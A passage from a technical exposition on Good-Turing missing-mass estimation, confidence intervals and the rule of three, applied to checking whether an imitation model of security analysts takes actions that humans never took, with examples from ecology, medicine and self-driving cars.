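This estimate applies to a new analyst from the same population, while the figure of 0% applies to the next response from one of the original 100. Which figure to use depends on whether the imitator is supposed to reproduce this particular team or analysts in general. If the target is analysts in general, each analyst is one independent draw, so the log contains 100 draws, and recording another 10,000 responses from the same people would not add any.

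Ecologists face a similar problem when they sample many sites, because animals of the same species often live close together. In *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2013) count each species once per site, however many individuals live there, and base their estimate on the number of species found at exactly one site. If we treated each analyst as a site, this method would ignore how often each analyst uses a response. If every analyst uses nine common types and one private habit, the estimate is 10%, even though private habits make up only 5% of the responses. The 10% correctly estimates the share of a new analyst's repertoire that would be new, but the imitator's unseen mass is a share of responses.

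Such clusters can also form within a shift, where analysts may copy one another, or within a single attack, which can set off dozens of alerts that all get the same response. In these cases, the team should leave out the whole shift or the whole attack.

### Runs of the same action

Some logs have no obvious clusters, but each response still depends on the one before. A standard model for this is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next response depend only on the current one. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) shows that Good-Turing can fail completely when a chain tends to stay in its current state.

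Suppose an analyst repeats the previous response 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random from 100,000 equally likely types. A log of 10,000 responses will contain about 1,000 random picks, so it will miss about 99% of the types, and of the long-run probability. A type will usually appear exactly once only if the analyst picks it at random and the next response is also a random pick, which is the case for about 1% of responses. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing probability is therefore about 1%, although the true value is about 99%.

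Pananjady and colleagues correct this by leaving out a window of responses instead of one. For each response, their estimator ignores everything less than τ places away in either direction and checks whether the same type occurs anywhere else. The estimate of the missing mass is the share of responses with no match. At τ = 1 this is the ordinary Good-Turing estimate. At τ = 100 it gives about 99% in the example above, because runs of the same response almost never last that long. The calculation is quick because it uses only the first and last positions of each type.

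The right window depends on the mixing time, T, which measures how long the chain takes to forget where it started. More precisely, it is the number of steps after which the probabilities are within 0.25 of their long-run values in total variation distance, whatever the starting point. With a suitable window, the mean squared error is at most a constant multiple of

(T / n) × ln(n / T).

In the worst case, no estimator can do better than T/n, so only the logarithm in the bound could be improved. The effective sample size is n/T instead of n. In the example, T is 14, so the 10,000 responses are equivalent to about 700 independent ones. The number of possible types doesn't appear in the bound.

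In simulations of a chain that stayed in the same state half the time, the error of the ordinary estimate did not shrink as the log grew, but a window of 8 was enough to fix this. Pananjady and colleagues also took passages of various lengths from Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* and estimated what share of the novel consisted of words missing from the passage, but here all the windows they tried, including τ = 1, gave similar errors. Dependence harms the estimate most when it causes repeats that would not otherwise occur.

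A window helps only if the repeats are close together. When 100 analysts work in parallel, one analyst's five uses of a private habit may be spread over the entire log, so the team still needs to leave out all of a person's actions together.

### Logs that change or lose their odd entries

All these estimates assume that future responses resemble those in the log. If the company gives its analysts a tool for wiping laptops remotely, every response that uses the tool will be new, and the old counts can't be used to predict how many there will be. Church and Gale's two half-years of news also differ from each other, but less sharply.

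Pananjady and colleagues' procedure for choosing the window can also check for drift. It measures what share of responses in the last third of the log are of types absent from the first third, and compares this with the Good-Turing estimate from the first third alone. Suppose the estimate is 6%, but 11% of the responses in the last third are new. If a wider window closes the gap, runs of repeated actions probably caused it. If a gap remains at every reasonable window, the analysts' behaviour has probably changed. The team should then rely on recent data, and test older responses only against newer ones.

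Editing the log can distort the estimate as much as drift can. Suppose a reviewer deletes 240 of the alert log's 300 singletons as mistakes. The estimate falls from 3% to 60/9,760, or 0.6%, although the analysts behave exactly as before. If the reviewer judged each response on its own merits, the new figure is a valid estimate for responses that would pass the same review. But if the reviewer deleted responses because nothing else in the log resembled them, the figure isn't valid for any population. Removing duplicates would instead raise the estimate to 100%, because all 620 remaining entries would be singletons.

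### Checks before using an estimate

- Write down the grouping rule before counting, and have two people apply it separately to the same few hundred responses. If they disagree about many of the singletons, the rule is too vague.
- List some harmful actions that no analyst should take, and see which type each would belong to. If one belongs to a type already in the log, split that type.
- Repeat the calculation with finer and coarser types, and report all the results.
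- Leave out whole people, shifts and incidents in turn. If the estimate rises, use the higher figure for new people, shifts or incidents.
- Compare the end of the log with the beginning.
- Find out what anyone deleted from the log, and why.

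## How far the estimate can be trusted

Good-Turing estimation puts the missing mass of the alert log at 3%, but another 10,000 responses from the same analysts might contain 280 or 320 singletons, which would change the estimate to 2.8% or 3.2%. A confidence interval accounts for this variation, but its width depends heavily on the method. At 95% confidence, one method gives a range of 0% to 82% for the alert log, and another gives 2.56% to 3.44%.

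The missing mass that these intervals estimate varies from log to log, because each log has its own unseen set. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025) point out in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* that the missing mass is not a fixed property of the population and cannot be calculated from the sample. If the team recorded many logs of 10,000 responses and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the missing mass of their own log.

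### Bounds that hold for any human distribution

A distribution-free bound holds whatever the analysts' probabilities are, provided that the responses are independent draws. McAllester and Schapire proved an early one in 2000. With probability at least 1 − δ, the Good-Turing estimate differs from the missing mass by at most

2/n + √(2 ln(3/δ) / n) × (1 + 2 ln(3n/δ)).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the margin of error for the alert log is 0.0002 + 0.0286 × 27.6, or 0.79. The interval is 3% plus or minus 79 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

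The proof depends on how much the missing mass could change if one response in the log were different. Replacing the only occurrence of a type adds that type's probability to the missing mass. Very common types don't matter here because they almost never occur only once, so McAllester and Schapire set a probability threshold above which a type is almost certain to be in the log. For the alert log the threshold is 0.27%. The bound is very wide because it allows each of the 10,000 responses to change the missing mass by about that much.

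They also proved a tighter bound in one direction:

p(U) ≤ N1/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) / n).

This gives an upper limit of 3% + 9.2%, or about 12.2%. They left open whether a similar bound holds in the other direction.

McAllester and Ortiz give a simpler argument for both directions in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*. The missing mass is a sum over action types, in which type i contributes its probability p_i if it is absent from the log and zero if it is present. When one type is absent, other types fill its places in the log, so they are less likely to be absent themselves. The contributions therefore tend to offset one another, and any limit this method gives on the spread of independent contributions also applies to the real ones.

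No single type can make the sum vary much, either. An action with a probability of 5% would add five percentage points if it were absent, but it is practically never absent from 10,000 responses. The phone call to the hotel is usually absent, but adds only 0.002 points. In general, the variance of type i's contribution is at most p_i² e^(−np_i). The quantity p e^(−np) never exceeds 1/(en), where e is about 2.718, so the variances of all the contributions add up to at most

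Σ p_i × 1/(en) = 1/(en).

For 10,000 responses, this limits the standard deviation of the missing mass to 0.61 points, whatever the distribution.

Standard inequalities do not account for this trade-off. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the most each type could contribute, so an action with a probability of 70% widens the bound as though it might easily go missing. Berend and Kontorovich refined the analysis in 2013. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017) show in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* that the variance of the missing mass is at most 2/n² times the expected number of types seen twice. Using the alert log's 110 such types as a stand-in for the expected number gives a standard deviation of at most about 0.15 percentage points. For a log like this one, most of the uncertainty comes from the number of singletons rather than from the missing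 mass itself.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a bound of this kind to relate a language model's false statements to the share of facts that appear once in its training data. They combine three limits, shown here with their values for the alert log:

- The bias of the Good-Turing estimate is at most 1/n, or 0.01 points.
- The missing mass stays within √(ln(4/δ)/n) of its own average, or 2.1 points.
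- The singleton share stays within √(2 ln(4/δ)/n) of its average, or 3.0 points, because changing one response can change N1 by at most two.

Adding these and rounding up slightly gives

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/δ) / n),

which is 5.1 points. The interval for the alert log is therefore 0% to 8.1%. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about a million responses. A newer bound by Favaro and Naulet, which Chang and colleagues restate, also uses the number of different types in the log. With 620 types, it gives 0% to 7.7%.

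### The smallest error any method can guarantee

Estimators can also be judged by their mean squared error, and the minimax risk is the lowest such error that any estimator can guarantee for every distribution. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that for large n it lies between 0.25/n and 0.6179/n. Acharya, Bao and colleagues, in *Improved Bounds for Minimax Risk of Estimating Missing Mass*, narrowed the range to between 0.570/n and 0.608/n. The worst-case error of Good-Turing is 0.608/n. Their paper only outlines the proof of that figure, and Skorski (2021) proved it rigorously in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*.

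For a log of 10,000, the square roots of these errors are about 0.75 and 0.78 points. A better formula could therefore lower the worst-case error by at most about 0.03 points. Acharya and colleagues suspect that such a formula exists, because they found one that does better when all types are equally likely. That formula uses the number of different types in the log to estimate the total number of types.

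For a log of this length, the Good-Turing estimate has its largest expected error when the population has about 11,700 equally likely types of response, of which the log would miss about 43%. Human behaviour is rarely spread so evenly. The worst-case error is also smaller if a team knows that the number of possible types is limited. With at most 1,000 types, Skorski's formula gives a worst-case error of about 0.29 points.

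Chebyshev's inequality turns a mean squared error into an interval. The probability of an error larger than t is at most the mean squared error divided by t². Setting this to 5% gives

t = √(0.608 / (0.05 × 10,000)) = 0.035,

or 3.5 points, if we ignore a correction of order 1/n² in the squared error. The resulting interval, 0% to 6.5%, is narrower than the one from Kalai and colleagues' formula. The order reverses at higher confidence levels. At 99.9%, Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of 25 points and the formula gives 7.

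### Intervals for logs with many singletons

Much narrower intervals are possible if the error approximately follows a normal distribution. Its size comes from a short calculation. Consider what one rare type adds to the difference between the Good-Turing estimate and the missing mass. If the type occurs exactly once, it adds 1/n. If it is absent, it adds −p_i, and otherwise it adds nothing. These contributions almost cancel on average, so the variance is close to the average square:

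(1/n²) × P(type i occurs once) + p_i² × P(type i is absent).

For a rare type, the second term is almost equal to 2/n² times the chance that the type occurs exactly twice. Summing over all types, and using the log's own counts in place of their expected values, gives

standard error ≈ √(N1 + 2 N2) / n.

For the alert log, the standard error is √520/10,000, or 0.228 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 0.447 percentage points, so the interval is 2.55% to 3.45%. Chang and colleagues call this the Normal interval.

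An older interval, which Esty introduced in 1983, subtracts N1²/n under the square root:

N1/n ± 1.96 × √(N1 + 2 N2 − N1²/n) / n.

The subtraction accounts for the log's fixed length, so that more occurrences of one type leave room for fewer of the others. It reduces the square root to √511 and the margin to 0.443 points. The same expression appears in the formula Rajaraman and colleagues derived for Good-Turing's mean squared error. In Chang and colleagues' simulations, however, the Normal interval contained the true missing mass more often, sometimes significantly more often. Since it widens the alert log's margin by only 0.004 points, it is the better choice.

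The normal approximation breaks down when there are few singletons. Suppose the log comes from the alert system with eight buttons, seven pressed many times and the eighth never. N1 and N2 are both zero, so the normal interval shrinks to the single point 0%. Chang and colleagues instead treat the number of singletons as a Poisson count, the usual model for rare events, which gives an interval from 0% to 0.037% for this log.

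They recommend the Poisson interval when √(N1 + 2 N2) is below 2, and the Normal interval otherwise. To test this rule, they simulated 5,000 samples for each of many settings. In one family of distributions, each type's probability was a fixed fraction of the previous type's. The Normal interval worked well when that fraction was 90%, but the Poisson interval did better when it was 10%. The combined rule worked well in both cases. For the alert log, √(N1 + 2 N2) is 22.8, far above the cutoff, so the Normal interval applies.

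A narrow interval can still be wrong if the draws are not independent. In the log of 100 analysts with private habits, no response appears exactly once, so the Normal interval is again the single point 0%, although 5% of a new analyst's responses would be new.

Chang and colleagues also tested the Normal interval on real text, the tweets of the singer Ariana Grande and the television host Jimmy Fallon. They randomly divided each person's writing into two parts, calculated intervals from one part and checked them against the other. The intervals were mostly right about words that occurred a few times in the first part, but they tended to underestimate the share of words that were new. They suggest this may be because some names and topics are popular only briefly and appear in a single tweet. They say the normal approximation could also have caused the underestimates.

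### Counting new actions in fresh data

A more direct method, held-out counting, is to freeze the log, record more responses and count those whose types the log doesn't contain. Because the log is frozen, U is a fixed set and each new response falls in it with probability p(U), so the count follows a binomial distribution.

Suppose 150 of 5,000 fresh responses are new. The estimate is 3%, and the exact 95% interval is about 2.5% to 3.5%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, a count of 150 or more would have a probability of 2.5%. If it were at the upper limit, a count of 150 or less would have that same probability.

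This is about as wide as Esty's interval and takes 5,000 more responses, but it needs no assumptions about how the team obtained the original log, which may contain clusters, runs of repeated actions or deletions. Only the fresh responses must be independent draws from the behaviour the imitator is supposed to copy. The team must not add them to the log during the count, so if two analysts phone the hotel, both calls count as new.

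A team that can't collect more data can split its log. If 70 of the last 2,000 responses are of types absent from the first 8,000, the exact interval for the missing mass of those first 8,000 is about 2.7% to 4.4%. The upper limit also applies to the full log, but the lower limit does not, because adding responses can only remove types from the unseen set.

When responses from the same person resemble one another, the team should test new people and treat each person's share of responses absent from the demonstration data as one observation. Suppose these shares average 5% among 20 new analysts, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is then about 3.6% to 6.4%.

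Repeated checks need wider intervals. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of error when a team calculates it once, at a sample size set in advance. If the team recalculates it after every 1,000 responses and stops when it likes the answer, the chance of error is higher. For five planned checks, the team can use a 99% interval each time, which keeps the total chance of error to at most 5%. With 150 new responses out of 5,000, the 99% interval is about 2.4% to 3.7%. For monitoring with no planned end, the team can allow an error chance of 2.5% at the first check and halve it at each later one, so the total never exceeds 5%.

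The same approach works for Good-Turing intervals on a growing log. With the formula that Kalai and colleagues use, it widens the interval only slightly, since raising confidence from 95% to 99% increases the margin from 5.1 to 5.9 points.

| Method | 95% interval | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| McAllester and Schapire, two-sided | 0% to 82% | Independent responses |
| McAllester and Schapire, one-sided | At most 12.2% | Independent responses |
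| Kalai and colleagues | 0% to 8.1% | Independent responses |
| Favaro and Naulet | 0% to 7.7% | Independent responses |
| Chebyshev's inequality | 0% to 6.5% | Independent responses, long log |
| Normal interval | 2.55% to 3.45% | Independent responses, many singletons |
| Esty | 2.56% to 3.44% | Independent responses, many singletons |
| 150 new out of 5,000 fresh responses | 2.5% to 3.5% | Independent fresh responses |

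### Small errors can hide large ratios

All these margins are in percentage points. An error of 0.05 points hardly matters if the missing mass is 3%, but it is larger than the missing mass itself if that is 0.03%. Testing whether an imitator takes unprecedented actions twice as often as people do requires a small relative error, which is the error divided by the true value.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no estimator of the missing mass has a relative error that shrinks to zero for every distribution as the log grows. They show that there is a constant ε > 0 and an infinite sequence of increasing sample sizes such that, for any estimator, some distribution makes the relative error exceed ε with probability greater than ε at every size in the sequence. The proof uses ε = 0.0001, so it doesn't rule out an estimator that stays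 within, say, a factor of two.

The proof uses distributions in which probabilities fall very quickly. Suppose the most common action has probability 1/2, and the others come in pairs with total probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. In each pair, one action gets a quarter of the total and the other gets three quarters.

The next example uses a log of 6,656 responses and the tenth pair of actions, x and y, which has a total probability of 1/2,048. In population A, x has a quarter of that total and y has three quarters, while in population B the shares are reversed. Everything more common has the same probability in both populations. All the later pairs together also have a probability of 1/2,048.

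Suppose the log contains x and every more common action, but neither y nor anything from a later pair. The missing mass is then

- in population A, (3/4 + 1)/2,048, or 0.085%
- in population B, (1/4 + 1)/2,048, or 0.061%.

The first figure is 1.4 times the second, but the log could have come from either population. An estimator uses only the log, so it must give the same estimate for both populations, and that estimate will be off by more than 16% for at least one of them.

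Mossel and Ohannessian show that this coincidence happens often enough to matter. They use a coupling, which draws responses from both populations together so that they match as often as possible. With this method, the two logs are identical and have the required form with a probability of more than 0.0002 at every sample size in the series. An estimator that was almost always accurate for both populations would have to be accurate for both in some of these cases, which is impossible.

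Each pair corresponds to one sample size. The pairs are taken in order, and for each one an arrangement is chosen that makes the given estimator fail at that size. Together, these choices define a single distribution on which the estimator fails at every size in the series.

The difference between populations A and B is only 0.024 percentage points, so the theorem is compatible with all the bounds above. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues give a simpler proof in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018). They draw the distribution at random from a Dirichlet process, a standard model in Bayesian statistics that usually produces probabilities that fall quickly. In the simplest version of this model, the missing mass after n responses averages 1/(n + 1) and has a standard deviation of nearly the same size, whatever the log contains, so its relative uncertainty doesn't shrink with more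 data.

### Heavy tails make ratios possible

Good-Turing works poorly on such distributions because they produce few singletons. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a log contains only about 1.4 singletons on average, whether it has a thousand responses or a million. The estimate jumps between 0, 1/n, 2/n and 3/n, while the true value is usually in between.

Mossel and Ohannessian cite a result by Ben-Hamou and colleagues that the ratio of the Good-Turing estimate to the missing mass approaches one whenever the expected number of singletons (actions seen exactly once) grows without limit. This happens when the distribution has a heavy tail, with a large share of the probability spread over many rare actions.

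The standard formal condition is regular variation. The number of types with a probability of at least x must grow roughly like x^(−α) as x approaches zero, for some α between 0 and 1. Equivalently, the probability of the j-th most common type falls roughly like j^(−1/α). Ohannessian and Dahleh proved in 2012 that Good-Turing's relative error shrinks to zero under this condition. Word frequencies often meet this condition, which helps explain why the method works well for language.

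The relative error can still shrink slowly as responses are added. Ayed and colleagues show that it shrinks roughly as n^(−α/2), and that no estimator can do better for every power law with a given α. Ben-Hamou and colleagues estimate α by dividing the number of singletons by the number of types, which for the alert log gives 300/620, or 0.48. At that rate, halving the relative error would take about 18 times as many responses. This is only a rough guide, because a pure power law with this α would produce about 77 types seen twice, not the 110 in the log.

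Nobody can confirm from a finite log that the tail stays heavy among actions too rare to appear in it. But the number of singletons does indicate how precise a ratio can be. The relative margin of the Normal interval is

1.96 × √(N1 + 2 N2) / N1,

or about 15% for the alert log. Suppose an imitator is known to put exactly 6% of its probability on unseen actions. Dividing 6% by the two ends of the Normal interval shows that this is between 1.7 and 2.4 times the human figure. With the interval of 0% to 8.1%, the ratio could be anything from 0.74 upwards, so the imitator might even be taking new actions less often than people do.

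If a different log of 10,000 responses contains three singletons and no types seen twice, the estimate is 0.03%, with a Poisson interval of about 0.006% to 0.088%. That interval is less than 0.1 percentage points wide, but an imitator whose unseen mass equals the estimate could have anywhere from 0.3 to almost 5 times the true human unseen mass.

Chang and colleagues also tested an interval derived directly from the relative error. For the alert log, this interval runs from 2.6% to 3.5%. In their simulations it was usually wider than the Normal interval and no more reliable, because its upper limit can become unstable. Dividing by the ends of the Normal interval is therefore preferable.

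Held-out counting avoids the impossibility theorem, which concerns the missing mass of the entire sample that the estimator uses. If the team freezes its log and keeps recording until it has seen 100 responses that are not in the frozen log, the relative margin is about 20% for any distribution with a missing mass above zero. The number of further responses this takes rises as the missing mass falls, from about 3,300 at 3% to about 330,000 at 0.03%.

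### Which interval to use

If the team can collect fresh responses, held-out counting is the best choice. It is exact, and it remains valid when the original log has many repeated or edited entries. It is also the only method here that tests the old log against current behaviour. To estimate a ratio, the team should plan the test around how many responses absent from the old log it needs, not the total it can record.

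For a single log of independent responses, the Normal interval is a sensible default if √(N1 + 2 N2) is at least 2. Below 2, the Poisson interval is safer, and a team should report an upper limit on the missing mass and avoid claims about ratios.

Claims that must hold even if the analysts' behaviour has an unusual distribution need distribution-free bounds. For the alert log, Chebyshev's inequality gives the narrowest of these at 95% confidence, but the formula from Kalai and colleagues gives a narrower bound than Chebyshev's at 99.9%. Both assume independent responses, and if the responses in the log are not independent, changing the formula will not make the interval valid.

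## Bounding one named kind of action that never occurred

A team may care more about one unseen action, such as switching off the alerting system, than about the whole unseen set. If nobody did this in 10,000 recorded responses, the team can be 95% confident that analysts do it in at most 0.03% of cases. This calculation, the rule of three, needs no assumption about how probability is spread over the other actions, but the team has to name the action without looking at the log.

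Let p be the probability that an analyst switches the system off. The chance that n independent responses contain no such case is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The limit is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/n. For 10,000 responses, the exact limit is 0.02995% and the approximation is 0.03%, or one alert in about 3,300. The approximation is always slightly too high. Eypasch and colleagues note in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) that even for 20 cases it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%.

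For an error chance of δ instead of 5%, the limit is ln(1/δ)/n.

| Confidence | Multiplier | Limit for 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.023% |
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.030% |
| 97.5% | 3.69 | 0.037% |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.046% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.069% |

If one case turns up, the 95% limit rises to about 4.74/n, or 0.047%.

As with the intervals for the missing mass, the confidence level is how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this bound is correct for these analysts.

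James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in their 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch and colleagues later applied it to well-known series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. No series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to the loss of a limb or to death. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, which correspond to series of roughly 750 and 25 patients. Eypasch and colleagues call it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on one such series.

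The rule also requires that the log would have recorded any case that happened. Switching off the alerting system might also stop the recording, and then a count of zero is not evidence that the action is rare. If the log captures only 80% of such cases, the limit becomes 3/(0.8n), or 0.0375%. As with Good-Turing, the draws must be independent. If switching the system off is a personal habit, we can conclude only that at most about 3% of analysts have it when the logs of 100 analysts contain no cases.

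### Small limits can hide a large total

Suppose people chose evenly among a million actions. A log of 10,000 responses would contain about 9,950 different actions. Each of the remaining 990,050 has a probability of 0.0001%, far below the rule of three's limit of 0.03%, so the limit is correct for every one. Yet together they have 99% of the probability. Adding up their limits gives 29,700%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

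A count of zero is informative for a class of actions named in advance, because the count could have been higher. Treating the entire unseen set as one class gives no such bound, because that set is defined from the log and its count is zero whether its probability is 1% or 99%.

A class named in advance can be broad. A team might list ten harmful actions, including switching off the alerting system and deleting the login records, and ask how often analysts take any of them. If the log contains none of the ten, their total probability is at most 0.03%. Bounding each action separately and adding the ten limits would give 0.3%. The class can include actions that nobody has thought of, as long as its definition determines whether any given response belongs to it.

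### Classes chosen after reading the log

Suppose that 1,000 types of response each have a probability of 0.05% and together make up half of what analysts do. About seven of them will be missing from a log of 10,000 responses. If a team picks one of these types before reading the log, there is a 0.7% chance that the type is missing and the team wrongly concludes that its probability is at most 0.03%. If the team instead applies the rule to a type it noticed was missing from the log, that conclusion is wrong every time.

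A class of action can be named years after the recording ended, as long as the person naming it hasn't seen the log. Even if the class was named beforehand, the bound can fail when the record was selected for its outcome, as when a surgeon publishes a record because it is perfect.

The simplest fix is to use fresh data. The team can draw as many candidate classes as it likes from the old log, then pick one and look for it in new responses. If it finds no case in 5,000 new responses, the upper limit on the class's rate is 0.06%.

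Another repair is to list all the classes of interest beforehand. If a class has a probability of p, the chance that it is absent is at most e^(−np). With K classes on the list, the chance that any class with a probability of p or more is absent is at most K e^(−np). Setting this equal to δ gives a limit that holds for all the absent classes at once:

p ≤ ln(K/δ) / n.

For 1,000 classes and 95% confidence, this is 9.9/10,000, or about 0.1%. For a million classes, it is only 0.17%. The bound holds even if the classes overlap.

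The team can also divide the 5% error chance unequally, as it can for repeated checks, to give the most important classes tighter limits. If the first class gets 2.5% and each later class gets half as much as the one before, the limit is 0.037% for the first class and 0.099% for the tenth.

Some classes need no higher limit even though they depend on the log. Suppose the team has fixed a scale that scores every response by the damage it could do. The class "more damaging than anything in the log" still has a limit of 3/n, which is 0.03% for 10,000 responses. Analysts exceed some score on the scale with a probability of exactly 0.03%. The class can be more probable than 0.03% only if all 10,000 responses fell below that score, which has a 5% chance of happening.

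Gaps in the middle of a scale are harder. A reader of the log might notice that nobody took between 40 and 45 minutes to respond. There are infinitely many such intervals, so K is infinite, but the family is simple as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every possible subset. Given two points on a line, intervals can pick out neither, either one alone, or both. Given three, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2.

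For a family with VC dimension d, a standard result in learning theory gives a limit that holds for every absent class in the family at once:

p ≤ (2/n) × [d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)].

At 95% confidence, this bound is 0.70% for intervals and 2.6% for a family with d = 10. The formula is loose because it covers every family of the same dimension. For response times, which never tie exactly, a direct calculation bounds the probability of the widest gap by ln((n + 1)/δ)/n, or 0.12%.

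The family of all possible sets of actions has infinite VC dimension, and it always includes the set of unseen actions. If a class can be chosen with complete freedom, the only remaining bound on its probability is the bound on the missing mass, since any absent class is a subset of the unseen actions.

| How the team chose the absent class | Limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One class, without seeing the log | 0.03% |
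| Anything above the highest recorded score on a fixed scale | 0.03% |
| From a list of 1,000 made beforehand | 0.10% |
| Any gap between recorded response times | 0.12% |
| From a fixed family with VC dimension 10 | 2.6% |
| Any class at all (top of the Normal interval) | 3.45% |

### Testing an imitator on one action

Suppose the imitator switches off the alerting system in 0.1% of cases. If analysts did so equally often, the chance of finding no case in 10,000 responses would be 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. This is unlikely enough to reject the imitator as a model of analysts on this action. Since the upper limit on the human rate is 0.03%, the imitator takes the action at least 3.3 times as often as analysts do. If the action was one of 1,000 on a list, the limit rises to 0.099%, and the imitator's rate is only slightly above it.

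A model that gives the action 0.001% is beyond the reach of this log. If analysts had the same rate, a log of 10,000 would contain no case 90% of the time. The number of human responses needed to refute a model, if none of them contains the action, is about 3/g, where g is the model's probability:

| Imitator's probability | Human responses needed without a single case |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
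| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 |
| 0.0001% | 3,000,000 |

These figures assume that the team knows the model's probability exactly. Thousands of different texts from a language model might switch the system off, so the team may have to estimate the probability by sampling responses and counting. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 sampled responses switch the system off, compared with none of the 10,000 human ones. If the two rates were equal, each of the ten cases would be as likely to come from an analyst as from the model, and the chance that all ten came from the model would be 1 in 1,024. That is weaker evidence than the earlier 1 in 22,000, but the team can usually draw more samples easily. If 1,000 of a million sampled responses switched the system off, the chance would fall to about 1 in 21,000.

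Falling below the limit is only weak evidence that a model matches the analysts. A model that gives switching the system off a probability of 0.02% passes whether analysts do it once in 5,000 alerts or never. The zero count is mild evidence against that model, because the chance of seeing no case is 14% if the human rate is 0.02% and 100% if the rate is zero. The test also can't detect a model that gives an action too little weight, so a model that never phones the hotel would pass even though analysts occasionally do. An error too small for the log to reveal can still matter if an optimizer later multiplies it.

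### Single estimates and the charge of pessimism

A decision about costs often needs a single estimate of p instead of an upper limit, and the observed frequency of zero is a poor estimate. The engineer Raymond Freeman found 13 ways to assign a frequency to something that has never happened, according to the blog Stratigery.

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of an event seen r times in n trials as (r + 1)/(n + 2). It is add-one smoothing with two outcomes, here "switches the system off" and "does anything else". For the alert log, it gives 1/10,002, or about 0.01%.

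The rule follows from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before any data are seen. After n responses without a case, there is a 95% probability that p is below about 3/(n + 1). This bound is nearly the same as in the rule of three, but here the 95% is a probability about p itself.

Other priors meant to express ignorance give different answers. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) examines a family of symmetric priors that runs from the uniform prior to priors with nearly all their weight close to 0 and 1. After zero events, the upper limit ranges from the uniform prior's value down to almost 0. For the alert log, the Jeffreys prior, a common choice in the middle of this family, gives an estimate of 0.005% and an upper limit of 0.019%. All these priors put half their weight on values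 of p above 50%, which nobody would believe about a serious complication or about analysts switching off their own alerts.

Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on real knowledge instead. One of their examples, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior with an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the estimate is 0.022% and the upper limit is 0.11%.

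Such results depend heavily on the prior. Suppose that two security managers both expect analysts to switch the system off once in 100,000 alerts, but the first gives this expectation the weight of 1,000 earlier responses and the second gives it the weight of 100,000. With the beta distributions that Winkler and colleagues use, after 10,000 responses without a shutdown, the first manager's estimate is one in 1.1 million and the second's is one in 110,000. The first manager's estimate is lower because the new data count for more against a weaker prior.

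None of these priors can support the conclusion that analysts never take the action, because they all give zero probability to p being exactly zero. A different prior could start with a 50% chance that p is zero. If the alternative is that analysts take the action once in a million alerts, 10,000 responses without the action raise that chance only to 50.2%.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson argue in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (2013) that 3/n is too pessimistic for decisions because it describes a worst case, and that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. They propose 2/(5n), which approximates the estimate that minimizes the largest expected error. For the alert log, 2/(5n) is 0.004%.

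In one of their examples, a hospital changed its treatment of sepsis and then had no preventable deaths among 50 patients, compared with a national rate of 1%. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%, while their formula gives 0.8%, which they read as a sign that the change reduced the risk. That reading is too generous, because at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing no preventable deaths among 50 patients would still be about 61%.

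Winkler and colleagues have a stronger objection, that a high estimate isn't always the cautious one. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. Using the supposedly cautious 3/13,000 as the rate of false positives gives Casey less than a 2% chance of having the disorder, while using 1/14,000, the average under a prior based on expert advice, gives 5.3%.

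The right number therefore depends on its use. Estimating expected costs requires an average over the plausible values of p, weighted by a defensible prior, while testing an imitator requires the upper limit. If a team treated 0.004% as the human rate, it would reject a model that took the action 0.01% of the time, even though analysts with the same 0.01% rate would produce a log without the action 37% of the time.

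### Self-driving cars

Road safety researchers use the same arithmetic with the roles reversed, since the human rate is well known and the machine has the short record. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are as safe as people. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Solving the exact formula for n gives

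n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

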